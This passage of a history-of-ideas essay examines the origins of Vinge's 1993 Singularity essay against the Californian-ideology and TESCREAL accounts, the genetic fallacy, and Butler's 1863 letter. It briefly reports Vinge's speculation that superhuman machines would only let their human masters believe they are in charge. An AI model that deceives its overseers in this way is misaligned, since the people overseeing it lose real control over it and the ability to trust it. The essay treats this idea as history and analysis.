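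The closest match in content concerns robots. Barbrook and Cameron noted that Thomas Jefferson, a hero of the free-market Internet enthusiasts, installed gadgets at his house that spared him from facing the enslaved people who served him. They saw AI as a modern version of his wish to avoid them. In their view, white Californians depended on poorer and darker-skinned workers, feared those workers would rebel, and dreamed of replacing them with loyal machines. They compared this dream to the Golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend, and to Isaac Asimov's robots.

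Vinge's essay contains almost exactly that dream. His "willing slave" illustrates what he calls "the Asimov dream", which he considers wonderful. Near the end he imagines an ideal future in which people who choose not to change might at least seem to be "masters of godlike slaves".

Vinge doesn't believe in it, however, because he thinks a superhuman mind would not be anyone's tool. The slaves at the end of the essay only let their masters think they are in charge. He also worries about what might happen to machines with human-level minds, whereas Barbrook and Cameron treat the machines as inanimate and worry only about the people who build and maintain them.

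The two essays differ most sharply on a question of fact. Barbrook and Cameron wrote that technology "can never remove the necessity for humans to invent, build and maintain these machines". Vinge adopted Good's argument that a clever enough machine would do the inventing. AI systems can now do long programming jobs, so "never" looks too strong, at least for inventing.

The "willing slave" is in the NASA text, but Vinge or an editor removed it for Whole Earth Review. The passage that best fits a London critique of Californian fantasies therefore reached an audience of engineers in Ohio but not the Californian magazine's readers. The cut probably had nothing to do with politics, but it shows the risk of guessing what a text contains from where it was printed.

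### Heaven and extinction

The TESCREAL account explains Vinge's fears better than the Californian ideology does. *Whose Safety?* (Ahmed et al., 2026) restates Gebru and Torres's argument that the TESCREAL movements, like Christianity, set a utopia against an apocalypse. A warning of extinction would then be part of the pattern, which Vinge's essay matches closely. He says that from one angle the future after the Singularity resembles people's happiest dreams, and from another it is much like his worst case. Just before the end of the essay, he quotes with approval the physicist Freeman Dyson's idea that God is what a mind becomes once it has grown past human understanding.

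The rest of the account fits less well. Ahmed et al. say that the movements took their idea of intelligence from the early eugenicists and their belief in IQ. Vinge does rank minds, from dogs through chimpanzees to people and beyond, but he is interested in gaps between species, and he dismisses written intelligence tests as something a person with a good workstation could already beat. He mentions that biology might improve the human intellect but hardly returns to the idea. The biological experiments he proposes involve electrodes and animal embryos, and he doesn't propose choosing which people should have children. He cites neither Julian Huxley nor any work on eugenics. Unlike longtermists, he doesn't add up the happiness of future populations.

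Stories that end in either paradise or destruction are thousands of years old, and Vinge, who grew up in Wisconsin and Michigan, had plenty of chances to meet one before he reached California or read a transhumanist. A resemblance to eugenics therefore does not show that he inherited the pattern from it. A critic would need to find a link, such as a book Vinge read or a teacher he followed. No such book appears in the list of 30 sources, but this is only moderate evidence against a link, since people absorb a good deal that they never cite.

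Brennan's doubt about the label is also relevant. Singularitarianism is one of the seven TESCREAL movements, and Vinge popularized the word "Singularity" among the people who later called themselves Singularitarians. If his essay fits that movement but hardly fits longtermism, calling him a TESCREAL thinker would suggest several beliefs he did not express. Saying which beliefs he shared is more informative.

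### Could any venue have counted against California?

A defender of a Californian origin can plausibly explain the Ohio symposium. Barbrook and Cameron wrote that the West Coast's technology industry had been living off "the fattest pork barrel in history", meaning decades of military contracts, and that public money had built the state's roads, irrigation and universities. Turner argues that the research laboratories and the counterculture shared ideas and ways of working long before the Internet. On either account, one would expect an essay like Vinge's, which he wrote as a state university professor at NASA's request and which Stewart Brand then wanted for his magazine.

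Turner's version is especially persuasive because the essay's route looks like his description of how Brand worked, finding an interesting idea in one community and carrying it to another. One of Vinge's sources, the biologist Lynn Margulis, had been in Brand's circle for years. Brand's CoEvolution Quarterly published her in 1975, when she and James Lovelock explained their theory that life regulates the Earth's atmosphere. Vinge compares the growing Internet to her picture of all life on Earth as a processor of data. Turner says that the counterculture found comfort in this view of the world as a single pattern of information. Vinge had evidently picked it up too, though he cites a later book that Margulis wrote in Massachusetts.

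But the two venues can't support the claim of a Californian origin if any other venue would have fit it equally well. If a countercultural magazine counts as evidence for California, and a government symposium also counts because California depended on government money, it is hard to think of a venue that would have counted against the claim. Even a London journal might not have, since Barbrook and Cameron also say that Europeans copied West Coast fashions.

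The reply also wrongly treats federal funding as evidence of a Californian connection. Federal spending built much of Silicon Valley, but NASA's laboratory was in Cleveland, and most of its engineers had no connection with Sausalito. Barbrook and Cameron's point about public money shows that the Californian industry had national roots, but it does not make the rest of the national research system Californian. If anything, it suggests that the symposium and the Californian industry both grew out of federal funding.

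Turner's theory makes some testable predictions. He says that Brand's forums produced new phrases and a shared way of thinking, which their members then took home. There is little sign of that here. The magazine passed on Vinge's idea largely unchanged, and when Brand returned to the subject in 1999, he treated it as something to avoid. Turner was also explaining why people came to link computers with equality and personal freedom, and an essay in which all humans become inferior to something else is an awkward example of that link.

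The case against a Californian origin is equally good. The essay's main argument, its key word and its first audience all came from outside California, and Vinge had begun writing about amplified minds before he moved west. On this view, California contributed only some helpful publicity and a professor who happened to live there. This case also goes too far if it treats his living there as a coincidence, because Vinge spent most of his adult life in California and went on developing the idea there. It is impossible to know whether he would have written the same essay in Michigan, though the story he published at twenty-one about an amplified chimpanzee suggests that he might have.

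### What a single essay cannot settle

Vinge's essay is a poor sample, since it is only one text and people study it because it became famous. If Californians were unusually good at making ideas famous, well-known essays about superhuman machines would tend to have Californian connections even if people everywhere were writing obscure ones. To find out whether California produced more than its share, a historian would have to collect such writings, including forgotten ones, before looking at where they came from, and then compare California with other regions that had as many engineers and science-fiction writers.

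The crudest version of the claim, that fears about superhuman machines began in California, is wrong whatever one decides about Vinge. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He argued that machines were evolving much faster than living things, that they would eventually rule over people, and that people should destroy them all immediately. California had then been a state for thirteen years and had no technology industry.

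Butler's letter does not rule out the weaker claim that California may have turned an old fear into a movement with institutes, funders and companies. The evidence would be in those organisations' records and in what their founders had read. Vinge's essay could be one early source for such a history, but it predates most of the organisations.

The forecast's origin also doesn't settle whether it is correct. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for judging a belief by where it came from when the reasons for it are available to check. Suppose a group would announce the coming of superhuman machines whether or not they were coming, because the announcement attracts investors. Then the announcement shouldn't change a listener's confidence in either direction. Discovering the group's motive removes any support its word had provided, but it isn't evidence that the forecast is false.

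An argument's origins matter more when readers have to take it on trust. Anyone can check Vinge's hardware trend, but his view that superhuman minds would come soon after human-level ones depends much more on his judgement, so it is reasonable to ask about his background and interests. Origins also affect how much agreement is worth. If ten technology executives predict a singularity because they all read the same few writers, their agreement is much weaker evidence than ten independent predictions would be. The same is true of ten critics who all took their history from one paper.

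The TESCREAL paper contains an argument that would be just as strong if eugenics had never existed. As Jaiswal (2025) summarises it in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres object to the plan of building a "safe" system whose applications are undefined. An engineer can test a bridge because its purpose is known, but it is much harder to say how to test a machine that is supposed to do anything. Vinge ran into this problem in 1993, when he imagined a machine that could grant "every safe wish" and added, in brackets, "whatever that means".
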